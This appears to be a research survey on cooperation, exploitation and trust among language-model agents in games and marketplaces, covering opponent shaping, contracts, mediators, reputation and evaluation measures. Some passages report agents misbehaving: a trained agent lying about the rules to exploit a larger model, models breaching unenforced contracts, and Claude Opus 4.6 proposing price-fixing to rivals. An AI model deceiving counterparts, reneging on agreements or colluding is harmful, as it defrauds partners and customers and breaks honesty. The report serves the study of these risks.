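The greedy agents earned only 0.7 points more from this than a copy of the summed-payoff agent would have, while the summed-payoff agent lost 32.4. A developer who measured only the greedy agents' gain would conclude that the summed-payoff agents were nearly safe from exploitation. Against Advantage Alignment agents, by contrast, a greedy agent earned 11.6 points less than a copy of its partner would have.

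These averages hide a split between training runs. In Trust-and-Split, two of the eight Advantage Alignment agents ended up at the greedy payoff of 27.5. The other six must therefore have averaged

(8 × 41.6 − 2 × 27.5) / 6 ≈ 46.3

with copies of themselves. If the failed agents also earned 27.5 against greedy partners, the other six earned about 25.8. The failures thus lower the self-play figure by 4.7 points and slightly raise the figure against greedy agents. Without them, the method achieves 84% of the gain for 17% of the cost.

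According to Piche and colleagues, in the failed runs the probabilities used to generate text stopped matching those used to update the model. The agents' language then drifted, and they often stopped following the required format. A developer can identify such an agent by its self-play score and discard it, but then has to train another, which takes about 48 hours on one high-end graphics processor.

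In Trust-and-Split, the agents earned 44.9 points when paired with summed-payoff agents, which always cooperate, while those partners earned only 37.1. The two failed runs may explain the whole gap. If the agents from those runs behaved like greedy agents, the agents from the other six earned about 43.0 points and their partners about 43.6.

The results in Split No-Comm are less reassuring. The agents averaged 134 points against a program that always divides the items efficiently, while the program got 102.7. Two runs failed in this game as well, but leaving them out on the same assumption still gives about 131 to 114. The agents evidently learned to take more than their share from a partner that never retaliates. An agent maximising its own payoff should do this, and a company might be content with it even though its trusting customers would not be.

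Prompting did not work as well as training. Piche and colleagues instructed an untrained model to play tit-for-tat and explained what cooperation meant in each game. The model mostly followed the strategy in the prisoner's dilemma but did not cooperate reliably in the other two games.

### Training an exploiter against a finished agent

Like Lerer and Peysakhovich, Piche and colleagues also trained new selfish agents against a partner that no longer changed.

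The Qwen agent first trained against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model from OpenAI, at its low reasoning setting. The Qwen agent did poorly in Trust-and-Split at first but began to exploit its partner after about 50 training steps, and the gap kept widening. It learned to misstate the rules. When it held scissors against rock, it would claim that scissors beat rock, that it therefore valued the coins more, and that its partner should ask for less. GPT-OSS-120B accepted such claims. In an example that the paper reproduces, it worked through the arithmetic without considering whether its partner was lying. The result held over three runs, each taking about 56 hours on one processor, so learning to exploit a much larger model took fairly little compute.

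Another Qwen agent learned the same trick against GPT-5 Nano after about 150 steps, though only in a single run. Both victims knew the rules of rock-paper-scissors, which was enough information to reject the lie.

New agents trained against fixed Advantage Alignment agents did not find a way to exploit them. They learned to cooperate, because cooperation earned them more than greed. The comparison with the two OpenAI models is uneven, because the Advantage Alignment agents had practised Trust-and-Split at length, while the OpenAI models had not and used little reasoning. The results show that a small trained agent can resist an exploiter that a large model without practice at the game cannot, but they don't separate the effect of opponent shaping from that of practice.

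### Where the evidence runs out

Piche and colleagues give no worst-case guarantee, and they trained their exploiters with only one learning method and a limited budget. The result against GPT-OSS-120B shows that exploits in conversation can be odd and hard to predict.

The method has so far worked only with Qwen 2.5 models. Piche and colleagues tried Olmo 3 7B, a model from another family, in Trust-and-Split with the same settings. All three runs broke down after roughly 400 steps and produced malformed text. Different settings might have fixed this, but developers cannot assume the published ones will work with other models.

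Doubts also remain about the original small-network result. Duque and colleagues reported that Advantage Alignment agents learned something close to tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce this in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* and failed in all six runs. They had to rebuild the experiment because its original code is not public, so the failure may come from an unpublished detail. The positive results with language models are not independent confirmation, because three of their six authors also worked on the original paper.

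Training requires the partner's advantages, and therefore access to its payoffs. In self-play the developer has these because it runs both sides, and the finished agent does not need them. But the developer must still simulate partners with realistic payoffs. An agent trained with buyers who care only about price may misjudge a buyer who mostly wants early delivery.

The games also don't involve the conflict over fairness. Both players are equally likely to hold the winning hand, so over many rounds the sum, the minimum and the Nash product all favour the same arrangement. Piche and colleagues paired each trained agent only with agents from the run with the same seed number, so their results don't show whether two Advantage Alignment agents from different runs would cooperate.

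All three games have two players. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) extends the update to more players by adding up the shaping terms for all the other players. The bracketed sum, which measures how the agent has fared, is the same in each term. With more than one partner, the update can therefore punish an honest one. If one of two partners cheats, the agent's past advantages fall, and the update then favours moves that hurt either partner.

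### Shaping a partner that does not shape back

Opponent shaping encourages cooperation mainly when both sides can do it. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) studies what happens when only one language agent shapes the other. Its method, ShapeLLM, is based on M-FOS, a successor to LOLA. M-FOS treats a long series of games as a single game during which the partner keeps learning.

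Each trial consists of five 20-round games. The partner is an ordinary learner that updates its strategy after every game. The shaper updates only at the end of the trial, based on its total payoff, so it can learn to sacrifice points early if this makes the partner easier to exploit later. The shaper's prompt contains the last round's moves and a running count of each outcome.

Both agents ran on Gemma 2 2B, a very small model, and the table shows their average payoffs per round:

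| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Its partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a bonus for the shaper | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, the shaper cooperated just enough to train its partner to cooperate, then gradually stopped cooperating. The partner ended up with a tenth of what it could have guaranteed itself by defecting. In Stag Hunt, two hunters do best by hunting a stag together, but each can catch a hare alone. The shaper led its partner to hunt the stag, because that was best for both. It also led its partner to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma once the researchers changed the shaper's payoffs so that mutual cooperation was worth the most to it.

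The same method can therefore improve the outcome for everyone or exploit the partner, depending on the shaper's incentives. Each agent chose a single letter per round and could not talk, so the results are weak evidence about negotiation in English. They are most relevant to agents that keep training on their own interactions. If a company updates its negotiating agent every week on last week's deals, a supplier could, over many deals, train it to accept worse terms.

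### Cooperation from a varied pool of partners

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) tested whether a sufficiently varied set of partners would make a shaping term unnecessary. They trained small sequence models, which choose each move from the whole history of the game, to maximise only their own payoffs in a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. The partner was another learning agent in half the games and a randomly generated strategy that reacted only to the previous round in the rest. The agents were not told which kind of partner they had.

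Weis and colleagues trained agents with each other and with random strategies, without telling them who their partner was. The agents learned to cooperate with each other. When the researchers told them who their partner was, or removed the random strategies, the agents learned to defect instead. Further experiments suggest why the original training led to cooperation. An agent that meets many strategies learns to work out its partner's strategy during the game and adapt to it, which makes it open to extortion. When two such agents try to extort each other, each makes the other more cooperative, and training reinforces this cooperation.

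Piche and colleagues' agents became greedy without the shaping term, even though they trained against earlier versions of themselves. Those versions were probably too similar to each other, whereas a random pool of opponents always includes some strategies that reward cooperation and some that punish greed. Weis and colleagues expect their approach to suit language models, which already adapt within a conversation, but they tested it only on small models in one game. The approach also leaves the agents open to extortion by a partner that doesn't adapt in return.

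### A learned rule and the game of Chicken

DUOS, which Lee and colleagues presented in November 2026, trains one small network to decide how another should change its strategy after each match. It rewards the first network for the agent's payoffs over a whole series of matches, so that the network can learn for itself whether to shape the agent's partner.

In the prisoner's dilemma, DUOS averaged 2.93 points per round with copies of itself, close to the maximum for a cooperating pair. Against an ordinary learner it averaged 3.96, while the learner got 0.90. By the last of 50 matches, the learner cooperated 93% of the time and DUOS only 16%. When Lee and colleagues made DUOS play its final strategy from the start, the learner cooperated just 14% of the time. DUOS must therefore have won the learner's cooperation by changing its behaviour over time.

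Lee and colleagues also trained DUOS against a series of exploiters. This training cut what a new exploiter could gain from 0.38 to 0.14 per round in matching pennies, a zero-sum game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the gain fell only from 0.11 to 0.08 per round, a difference that could be due to chance.

The game of Chicken shows that the trade-off can persist with learned rules. In Lee and colleagues' version, both players get 3 if they yield and 0 if they both insist. If only one yields, it gets 1 and the other gets 4, so an agent can guarantee itself 1 by always yielding. They entered two versions of DUOS, one trained on the prisoner's dilemma and one on Chicken itself, in a tournament that included M-FOS, which nearly always insists:

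| | Trained on the prisoner's dilemma | Trained on Chicken |
|---|---|---|
| Average tournament payoff | 1.81 | 2.11 |
| Payoff with a copy of itself | 2.92 | 2.90 |
| Payoff against M-FOS | 0.11 | 0.98 |
| Loss relative to the security level against M-FOS | 0.89 | 0.02 |
| Exploiter's gain over playing tit-for-tat | 0.02 | 0.89 |

The two versions cooperate equally well with copies of themselves, but which one looks more exploitable depends on whether we measure the exploiter's gain or how far the agent falls below its security level. The version trained on the prisoner's dilemma refuses to yield, so an exploiter gains almost nothing from it, but it falls far below its security level against a partner that never backs down. The version trained on Chicken protects its security level by giving in, which earns it a higher score in the tournament but lets an exploiter gain a lot by bullying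 it.

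## Can contracts, mediators and reputation make trust safer?

The remedies so far all change the agent, but a developer can't control the other agents it meets. The operator of the marketplace where they meet can instead change the rules, so that agents lose less by trusting and gain less by cheating. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four such changes: repetition, reputation, mediation and contracts. All four can work on agents that care only about their own payoffs.

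### Four changes to the prisoner's dilemma

In repeated games, a player who exploits another now risks losing that player's cooperation later. The folk theorem describes which outcomes players can sustain this way, but the same players have to keep meeting.

Reputation can deter defection even when agents keep changing partners, because each new partner sees a record of what the agent did before. If every later partner reads the record and defects in response, the agent loses as much from a single defection as it would against a grim trigger player. But agents who punish a defector end up with a defection on their own records. Tewolde and colleagues' proof uses a rule under which an agent loses its good standing only by defecting on a partner in good standing. To apply this rule, an agent must know about its partner's past partners, and about those partners' past partners too.

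In mediation, players can hand their decision to a third party. Suppose the mediator publishes this plan: if both players delegate, it cooperates for both, and if only one delegates, it defects for that one. The game becomes:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects | Partner delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 0, 5 |
| Agent defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Agent delegates | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

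Delegating to the mediator never earns the agent less than another move would, and it guarantees at least 1 point. The partner gets 3 by delegating too and at most 1 otherwise. So even in a single round, an agent that always delegates has no worst-case loss and no deviation gain, and it earns 3 with a copy of itself.

Contracts change the payoffs directly. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, had already let reinforcement-learning agents agree to binding transfers of reward. Suppose two players sign a contract under which whoever defects pays the other *t* points. If both defect, the payments cancel. Against a cooperator, an agent earns 3 by cooperating and 5 − *t* by defecting, so cooperating is better when *t* is more than 2. Against a defector, it earns *t* by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so *t* must also be more than 1. A payment of 3 satisfies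 both conditions:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 3, 2 |
| Agent defects | 2, 3 | 1, 1 |

Cooperation is now the best move whatever the partner does, and the agent's security level has risen from 1 to 3, so it can safely cooperate with a stranger. A payment of 1.5 would not be enough, because a player who defected on a cooperator would still earn 3.5, and the game would become Chicken.

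Tewolde and colleagues prove that each mechanism can support cooperation in equilibrium. For repetition and reputation, the result assumes that another round is likely enough. But universal defection remains an equilibrium, since players can refuse to delegate to a mediator or sign a contract. Experiments are needed to determine which equilibrium language agents reach.

### What CoopEval found

CoopEval uses four social dilemmas, games in which everyone gains if all cooperate but each player is tempted not to:

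- a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 2, 1, 3 and 0
- a public-goods game with three players, in which each point contributed returns half a point to everyone
- the traveler's dilemma, in which two sellers each choose a price from $2 to $5, and the cheaper one earns the lower price plus 2 while the other earns the lower price minus 2
- a trust game, in which one player decides whether to invest more with a partner, who decides whether to share the returns

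Tewolde and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They told each model to maximise its own points and ran every combination of models three times, for more than 50,000 decisions. In the repetition and reputation conditions, each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another, and the models saw the last three rounds. In the mediation and contract conditions, each model first proposed a mediator or a contract, and the models then voted on the proposals.

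In the table, 0 is what players earn if everyone defects and 1 is what they earn if everyone cooperates. The single-game columns put the paper's average payoffs on this scale:

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | Average | Average after selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.587 | 0.992 |
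| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.321 | – |
| Reputation, with past partners' records | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.227 | – |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Without a mechanism, the recent models defected nearly every time. Gemini 3 Flash did this even with its reasoning switched off, so reasoning can't fully explain why newer models cooperate less. GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

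Contracts did best on average, but repetition did better in the trust game. Mediation trailed contracts partly because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to the mediator. One well-designed proposal was often enough to get everyone to cooperate, so a weak model can benefit from a contract it could not have written.

Repetition lost much of its effect when partners changed every round. The average fell from 0.587 to 0.321, and to 0.227 when the models also saw the records of past partners, although in theory this extra information should help. The models even cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no history. Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, suggests that a contract makes the new incentives explicit, whereas an agent has to work out what a history implies. The agents also had no agreed norm for judging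 records. CoopEval tested only two designs, and a reputation system with a built-in norm might do better.

The last column shows the results under stronger pressure to earn points. Tewolde and colleagues simulated populations in which higher-earning models gained a larger share over 1,000 steps. With no mechanism, selection eliminated GPT-4o, the only model that regularly cooperated. With repetition, mediation or contracts, selection favored models that cooperated reliably, and the scores rose to nearly 1. This is encouraging, but the simulation only selected among six existing models. Nobody trained a new agent to exploit the contracts or mediators. Piche and colleagues used training of this kind to find that a small model could cheat a much larger one.

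### Cooperating with one's own kind

Agents might also cooperate because they know they think alike. If two agents always make the same choice, they either both cooperate or both defect, and both prefer mutual cooperation. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested this by telling nine models how similar their partner's decision-making was to their own, from 0% to 100%.

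In a single round of CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma, suppose the partner makes the same choice as the agent with probability *b* and otherwise defects. Cooperating then earns 2*b* on average and defecting earns 1, so cooperating is better when *b* is more than 1/2. Causal decision theorists object that the agent's choice has no effect on its partner's, so defecting still earns one point more whatever the partner does.

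Six of the nine models always defected at a score of 0% and always cooperated at 100%, with full cooperation starting at scores between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but never at higher scores.

When Kundu and colleagues calculated real similarity scores from how often models agreed on moral or personality tests, the models achieved about 72% of the possible gain from cooperation. Kundu and colleagues rank similarity scores second among the mechanisms, just above mediation, but they compare their prisoner's dilemma result with CoopEval's averages over four games. In the prisoner's dilemma alone, mediation scored 0.83 and repetition 0.77, so similarity scores would rank fourth.

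The simplest way for a dishonest agent to fake such a signal is to invent a high score, since many models don't check where it comes from. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated even when the score came from random coin tosses or die rolls. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B mostly ignored random scores, but when the score was 100%, they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively.

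A cheat could also imitate its target's way of explaining itself. When models read each other's reasoning and judged for themselves how similar they were, they gave high ratings even to models whose answers were very different. An agent could also answer every test question as its target would and then defect in the real game. A reliable signal would therefore need a trusted tester, who would also have to confirm that the agent in the marketplace is the one that took the test.

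### Who enforces the contract?

A contract protects an agent only if somebody can establish who broke it and make them pay. Suppose a judge detects a fraction *p* of defections and wrongly blames a fraction *f* of cooperators. The contract above then deters defection only if

(*p* − *f*) × *t* > 2

With 80% detection and 10% false blame, the payment must be more than about 2.9 points. If the evidence is poor, with say 50% detection and 30% false blame, the payment must be more than 10 points, and an honest agent has a 30% chance of having to pay it. The judge now faces the trade-off between false alarms and missed attacks that the agent faced before.

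Agents often break contracts that nobody enforces. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja and Zimmermann, 2026), Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol carried out 11-week supply contracts with a program that complied as long as they did. The models broke the contract in 16% to 90% of games, depending on the model and its role. The rate was highest for GPT-5.6 Sol as the customer, which typically withheld the final payment after all the goods had arrived. Making the contracts easier to fulfil did not reduce the breaches.

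Telling the models not to break contracts first, or that they would deal with the partner again, cut the rate to between 2.8% and 13.1%. But with both additions to the prompt, models in the supplier's role earned much less than a program that honors its contracts. A company therefore has a reason to leave out such instructions, whereas a penalty that the marketplace enforces applies to everyone.

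*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tested automatic enforcement in a board game in which players pay colored chips to move. Without contracts, players broke on average 32% of their promises to pay for each other's moves, with rates ranging from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B. On boards where each player needed the other's chips, both reached the goal 61% of the time without a contract and 79% of the time with a contract that a program carried out.

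When a judge model instead interpreted the players' negotiation on every turn, the figure fell to 46%. These contracts covered about as many moves as the automatic ones, but the players then made fewer of the extra trades they needed. So a natural-language contract can be worse than no contract. Programs can enforce a contract about chips because they have data on every chip, but a promise to write a good market report would be much harder to enforce this way.

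### Can agents trust the mediator?

A dishonest mediator could cooperate on the agent's behalf and defect on the partner's, leaving the agent with 0. Delegating therefore replaces the risk of a dishonest partner with that of a dishonest mediator. CoopEval avoids this problem by making the mediator's whole plan public and carrying it out faithfully. *Conditional Recall* (2025) points out that real mediators may pursue interests of their own, and that somebody may alter a program after the players have inspected it. Still, auditors can examine one widely used mediator more thoroughly than each agent can examine each partner, but a corrupt mediator would harm everyone who relied on it.

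### Buying and discarding a good name

Reputations are easy to fake when new identities cost little to create. ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for registries of AI agents and their ratings, and its contracts have run on the Ethereum blockchain since January 2026. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined ratings that seemed to come from Sybil attacks, in which one party poses as many reviewers. Removing the suspect ratings left many agents with no reputation, and *AgentValve* (2026) gives the shares as 15.8%, 77.9% and 86.8% of rated agents on three blockchains. It also reports that a single top rating would lift the typical agent above a trust threshold of 90.

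An agent can also build a good reputation honestly, cheat, and start again under a new identity, a problem that *Tempting the Agent* (2026) analyses. This strategy would succeed against the models tested in CoopEval, because they cooperated more with strangers than with partners that had just cooperated. Charging for new identities would deter it, but honest newcomers would also have to pay.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes tying every agent to a human principal, so that a hundred endorsements from one owner's agents no longer look like a hundred independent opinions. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng et al., 2026) instead rates sellers by the payments that link them to a buyer's trusted network. In simulated attacks involving 813 buyers, manipulating the ratings cost the equivalent of 20% of those buyers' total spending. This made manipulation about 23 times harder than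 with a standard method, though fraud would still be profitable if the potential gain were large enough.

### Cooperation at the customer's expense

Sellers who keep prices high are often in a prisoner's dilemma too, and customers pay more when the sellers cooperate. In CoopEval's traveler's dilemma, for example, a perfect score means that both sellers charge the highest price, which in a real market could be a cartel. A contract that fines defectors would work just as well against a seller who undercuts the others.

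Language agents can already collude without contracts. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) recounts a test by Andon Labs in which Claude Opus 4.6, running a simulated vending business, proposed common prices to its rivals. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), three patient language-model sellers raised prices 36% above the competitive level. The increase was only 11% with four sellers and 3% with five. Having language models compete with a simpler learning algorithm prevented lasting collusion.

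A marketplace can refuse to enforce price-fixing contracts, as courts generally do, but it can't easily stop sellers from meeting repeatedly. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) cites an experiment in which a rule against collusion was unreliable when it appeared only in the prompt but worked when the experimenters enforced it. Tewolde argues that evaluations should also account for who is harmed by cooperation, which would mean including customers in the welfare score.

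### What the agent still has to judge

In CoopEval, contracts closed about 79% of the gap between the score without a mechanism and full cooperation. When breaches are easy to prove and penalties are certain, the institution bears almost all the risk that a partner will defect after signing, so an agent no longer needs to be suspicious or decide how much to forgive.

The agent still has to avoid signing a bad contract. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.85 points in the public-goods game with contracts, less than the 1 point it would have earned if everyone had defected, while Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78. Claude's result varied widely between runs, but Tewolde and colleagues describe the model as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. In Sajja and Zimmermann's negotiations, 15.1% of the contracts were not mutually beneficial. Enforcement makes such mistakes worse because the agent can't back out.

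Contracts also leave disagreements about fairness to be settled in the negotiation. Wyse and colleagues let players agree to share their final points on boards where only one of them needed help. On 39% of these boards, the contract gave points to only one player. Contracts for specific moves were more balanced, but they benefited only the weaker player, so the stronger one had little reason to sign. In the $20 purchase, a contract can ensure that the supplier delivers at the agreed price, but the buyer's agent still has to decide whether to accept $119.

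## Which measure should training and evaluation use?

Whether an agent accepts $119 depends on which measure its developer trained it to optimise. The main candidates are worst-case exploitability, social welfare in self-play and cooperative robustness in cross-play, and they would produce quite different agents.

### What each measure rewards

A developer who minimises worst-case loss does not have to guess who the agent's partners will be. Unlike a score based on a particular set of partners, a guarantee on worst-case loss still holds if partners have read transcripts of the agent's past negotiations or exploit it in a way that no tester thought of.

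Constant defection has no worst-case loss in the prisoner's dilemma, but the same kind of caution can lead to large losses in other games. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested language models in a collective-risk game. Six players start with 40 units each, and in each of ten rounds they put 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool. If the final pool is below 120, a catastrophe wipes out everyone's remaining units with probability *p*. When *p* is 0.9, a player who contributes nothing can expect at least 4 units whatever the others do, and no other strategy guarantees as high an expected payoff. If all six players contribute nothing, they can expect 4 units each, whereas if each contributed 2 units per round, they would reach the target and keep 20 each.

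Social welfare in self-play measures joint gains directly and needs no outside partners. It also suits a model that often negotiates with copies of itself. But an agent that always cooperates never meets a defector in self-play, so it scores the same as tit-for-tat.

A good self-play score does not show that the agent understands the game, either. Four of the five models that Huynh and colleagues tested contributed about 2 units per round at every positive level of risk, and four of the five also contributed when *p* was zero and contributing could only lose them money. At *p* = 0.1, six agents that each contribute 2 units per round would get a perfect score on how often groups reach the target, but each would keep 20 units when it could have expected 36 by contributing nothing.

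Cross-play comes closest to the conditions an agent will face after release, and it reveals failures that don't appear in self-play. If five players contribute exactly 2 units per round and a sixth skips the last round, the pool reaches 118, just short of the target, and everyone's savings are at risk. Testers still have to look at individual payoffs. *When Agents Lie* (2026) reports that payoffs became unequal immediately in groups of models from different providers, that repetition did not correct this, and that overall cooperation figures can hide such exploitation.

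The weakness of cross-play is that its results depend on which agents are in the pool. Huynh and colleagues simulated populations in which agents copy whichever agent earns more. When the whole population was one group of six, the model that contributed the least won, because the smallest contributor in a group always earns the most. In a population of 30 that mixed at random, the model that contributed exactly its fair share won at moderate and high risk.

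### How many defectors does it take?

A small example shows how much the pool matters. Suppose a share *q* of an agent's partners always defect and the rest play tit-for-tat. The agent can either play tit-for-tat or always defect, and each game lasts ten rounds:

| | Partner plays tit-for-tat | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays tit-for-tat | 30 | 9 |
| Agent always defects | 14 | 10 |

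Tit-for-tat gains 16 points with a reciprocal partner and loses 1 point with a defector. It therefore earns more on average when 16(1 − *q*) is greater than *q*, which means when *q* is below 16/17, or about 94%. For a game of *n* rounds, the limit is (2*n* − 4)/(2*n* − 3):

| Rounds | Tit-for-tat earns more if defectors make up less than |
|---|---|
| 2 | never |
| 3 | 67% |
| 5 | 86% |
| 10 | 94% |
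| 100 | 99.5% |

In a two-round game, an agent earns 6 points from a reciprocal partner whether or not it trusts that partner, so trusting gains it nothing there and loses it a point against defectors.

A pure worst-case score ranks constant defection first at every value of *q*, even near zero. In the ten-round game, if one partner in a hundred is a defector, a developer who follows that score gives up almost 16 points per partner on average to avoid losing 1 point against each defector.

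Cross-play can go wrong in the opposite direction. Suppose the pool contains no defectors, but some partners cooperate unconditionally and the rest play tit-for-tat. Against an unconditional cooperator, constant defection earns 50 points and tit-for-tat earns 30. If more than 44% of the pool are unconditional cooperators, constant defection has the highest average payoff. A developer who scored agents by their own earnings in such a pool would select the agent that always defects.

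Scoring the sum of both players' payoffs removes this incentive but rewards an agent for accepting exploitation instead of retaliating. Over ten rounds, the payoffs of an unconditional cooperator and a constant defector add up to 50, compared with 23 for tit-for-tat and the same defector.

### Powers and Shoham's three criteria

Powers and Shoham proposed combining the measures. Their criteria for a learning algorithm in a repeated game are:

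- Safety: against any opponent, the agent's average payoff is at least its security level, minus a small margin ε.
- Targeted optimality: against any opponent in a class that the designer chooses, the average is within ε of what the best response would earn.
- Compatibility: in self-play, the average is within ε of the least the player would get in any Nash equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for both players.

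The algorithm must meet all three with probability at least 1 − δ after a number of rounds that does not grow too fast as ε and δ shrink. This limit on the number of rounds rules out algorithms that behave well only in the long run.

Powers and Shoham also built an algorithm that meets the criteria for a target class of opponents that choose their moves with the same probabilities every round. It starts with a bullying strategy, which holds out for the deal that suits it best. If the opponent's behaviour looks constant, it switches to a best response. Otherwise it keeps bullying if that has worked, and if not, it plays a best response to the opponent's recent moves. Whenever its average payoff falls below the security level, it plays its safest strategy for a while. In a tournament covering many kinds of games, with 200,000 rounds per match, the algorithm did better than its competitors against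 every opponent except itself, where it came a close second.

However, the criteria are weak enough that an agent that always defects in the prisoner's dilemma meets all three for the class of opponents that Powers and Shoham chose. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium of a single round, so the agent satisfies compatibility by earning 1 point per round with a copy of itself. Defection is also the best response to any opponent whose behaviour never changes, and it guarantees the security level. Tit-for-tat does not meet all three criteria, because it doesn't exploit unconditional cooperators.

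A later restatement in *Towards a Unifying Model of Rationality in Multiagent Systems* (2023) does not close this gap, because it still defines compatibility by the equilibria of a single round. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) has a better target, that learning should lead to a Pareto-efficient outcome. Two agents that always defect miss this target because both would be better off if both cooperated. No agent can reach it with a partner that always defects, so the book suggests beginning with partners that use the same or a similar algorithm.

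The criteria would therefore be useful for language agents if the self-play criterion required a Pareto-efficient outcome and the target class contained the partners that the developer wants the agent to do well with. If that class consists of tit-for-tat and constant defection, tit-for-tat passes every criterion in a long game and constant defection fails two of them. The class should exclude grim trigger players because an agent can't identify them without provoking them.

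Even the amended criteria don't account for deviation gain. Powers and Shoham acknowledge that their algorithm always yields to a bully, which satisfies the safety criterion but rewards bullying.

### Counting how the partner would have reacted

Ordinary regret favours constant defection even against tit-for-tat, because it ignores how the partner would have reacted. Crandall's disappointment measure corrected this, and Liu and colleagues propose a more general measure called repeated policy regret. It is the difference between

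- the most the agent could have earned with another strategy, if its partners had followed the same rules but reacted to its different moves, and
- what the agent actually earned.

The alternative strategy can depend on the history of play and can change from round to round, and so can the partners' rules. Here is how the two kinds of regret compare over ten rounds when the partner plays tit-for-tat:

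| Agent | Points earned | Ordinary regret | Repeated policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 20 | 2 |
| Always defect | 14 | 0 | 18 |

The best reply to this partner earns 32 points, only 2 more than tit-for-tat does. That gap stays the same however long the game lasts, while the defector's regret grows by 2 points with each extra round. Regret can also be calculated for the partner. A partner that cooperates with a tit-for-tat agent throughout has a repeated policy regret of 2 points, or 0.2 per round, which is the agent's deviation gain.

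Liu and colleagues also connect the measure to equilibrium. Under their conditions, if all players keep the measure low, the players' strategies approximate an equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game in which every threat is credible. In simulations of Stag Hunt, minimising a simplified version of the measure helped both players settle on hunting the stag together, the better of the game's two equilibria.

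Repeated policy regret has two drawbacks as the sole training target, though. Two agents that always defect have zero regret, because neither could have earned more from a partner that defects no matter what. And like the regret-based training discussed earlier, training on this measure alone would teach an agent to exploit partners that always cooperate.

The algorithms also have demanding conditions. Partners must have imperfect recall, and one of the two-player guarantees holds only if differences in history never change the probability of any of the partner's moves by more than a factor of 8/7. Under that limit, a partner that cooperates 80% of the time after good treatment could drop only to about 77% after a betrayal. Language agents can react much more strongly, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in Affonso's experiments.

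Repeated policy regret is more promising for evaluation than for guarantees. A developer can estimate it by running the same partner model repeatedly against different versions of the agent. Logs of past negotiations aren't enough, because they don't show how the partner would have responded to a different offer.

### The Concordia contest

The largest attempt to score language agents with varied partners was a contest at the NeurIPS conference in 2024. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes its design and results. Concordia is a text simulation in which agents describe their intended actions in plain English, and a language model acting as game master determines what happens. The contest had 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted a final agent. All the agents ran on Gemma 2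 9B, a small Google model, so the teams competed only on the prompts and code around it.

The contest used five kinds of scenario:

- Reality Show: contestants play the prisoner's dilemma, Chicken and Stag Hunt, with time to talk between decisions.
- Pub Coordination: friends with different favourite pubs want to spend the evening together, and a pub may close unexpectedly.
- Haggling: merchants bargain over the price of fruit.
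- Labor Collective Action: workers can strike for higher wages, but each is tempted to keep working and earn money while the others strike.
- State Formation: two villages threatened by raiders negotiate an alliance and then have to honor it.

Each agent played in two modes. In resident mode, copies of the agent filled most of the places in a scenario and a few strangers filled the rest, which tested whether the agent kept cooperating when newcomers joined. In visitor mode, the agent joined a majority of strangers and had to fit in with their customs. The organizers kept the final scenarios and many of the partners secret until the teams had submitted their agents. Most partners were open to cooperation, but some were not, so an agent that trusted everyone would lose points.

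An agent's score was its own return, rescaled so that 0 was the lowest possible result in that scenario and 1 the highest. The average was 0.426. Agents came close to 0.9 in one scenario but did poorly in most, and only five clearly beat a baseline agent designed to choose rationally.

Before the contest, the organizers labelled each scenario with the skills it would require. Agents scored 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Persuasion was the main skill separating the best agents from the baseline, while the lowest-scoring agents were bad at discouraging antisocial behaviour. Discouraging antisocial behaviour is the retaliatory half of reciprocity, so an agent that lacks this skill may look perfectly cooperative until somebody starts to free-ride.

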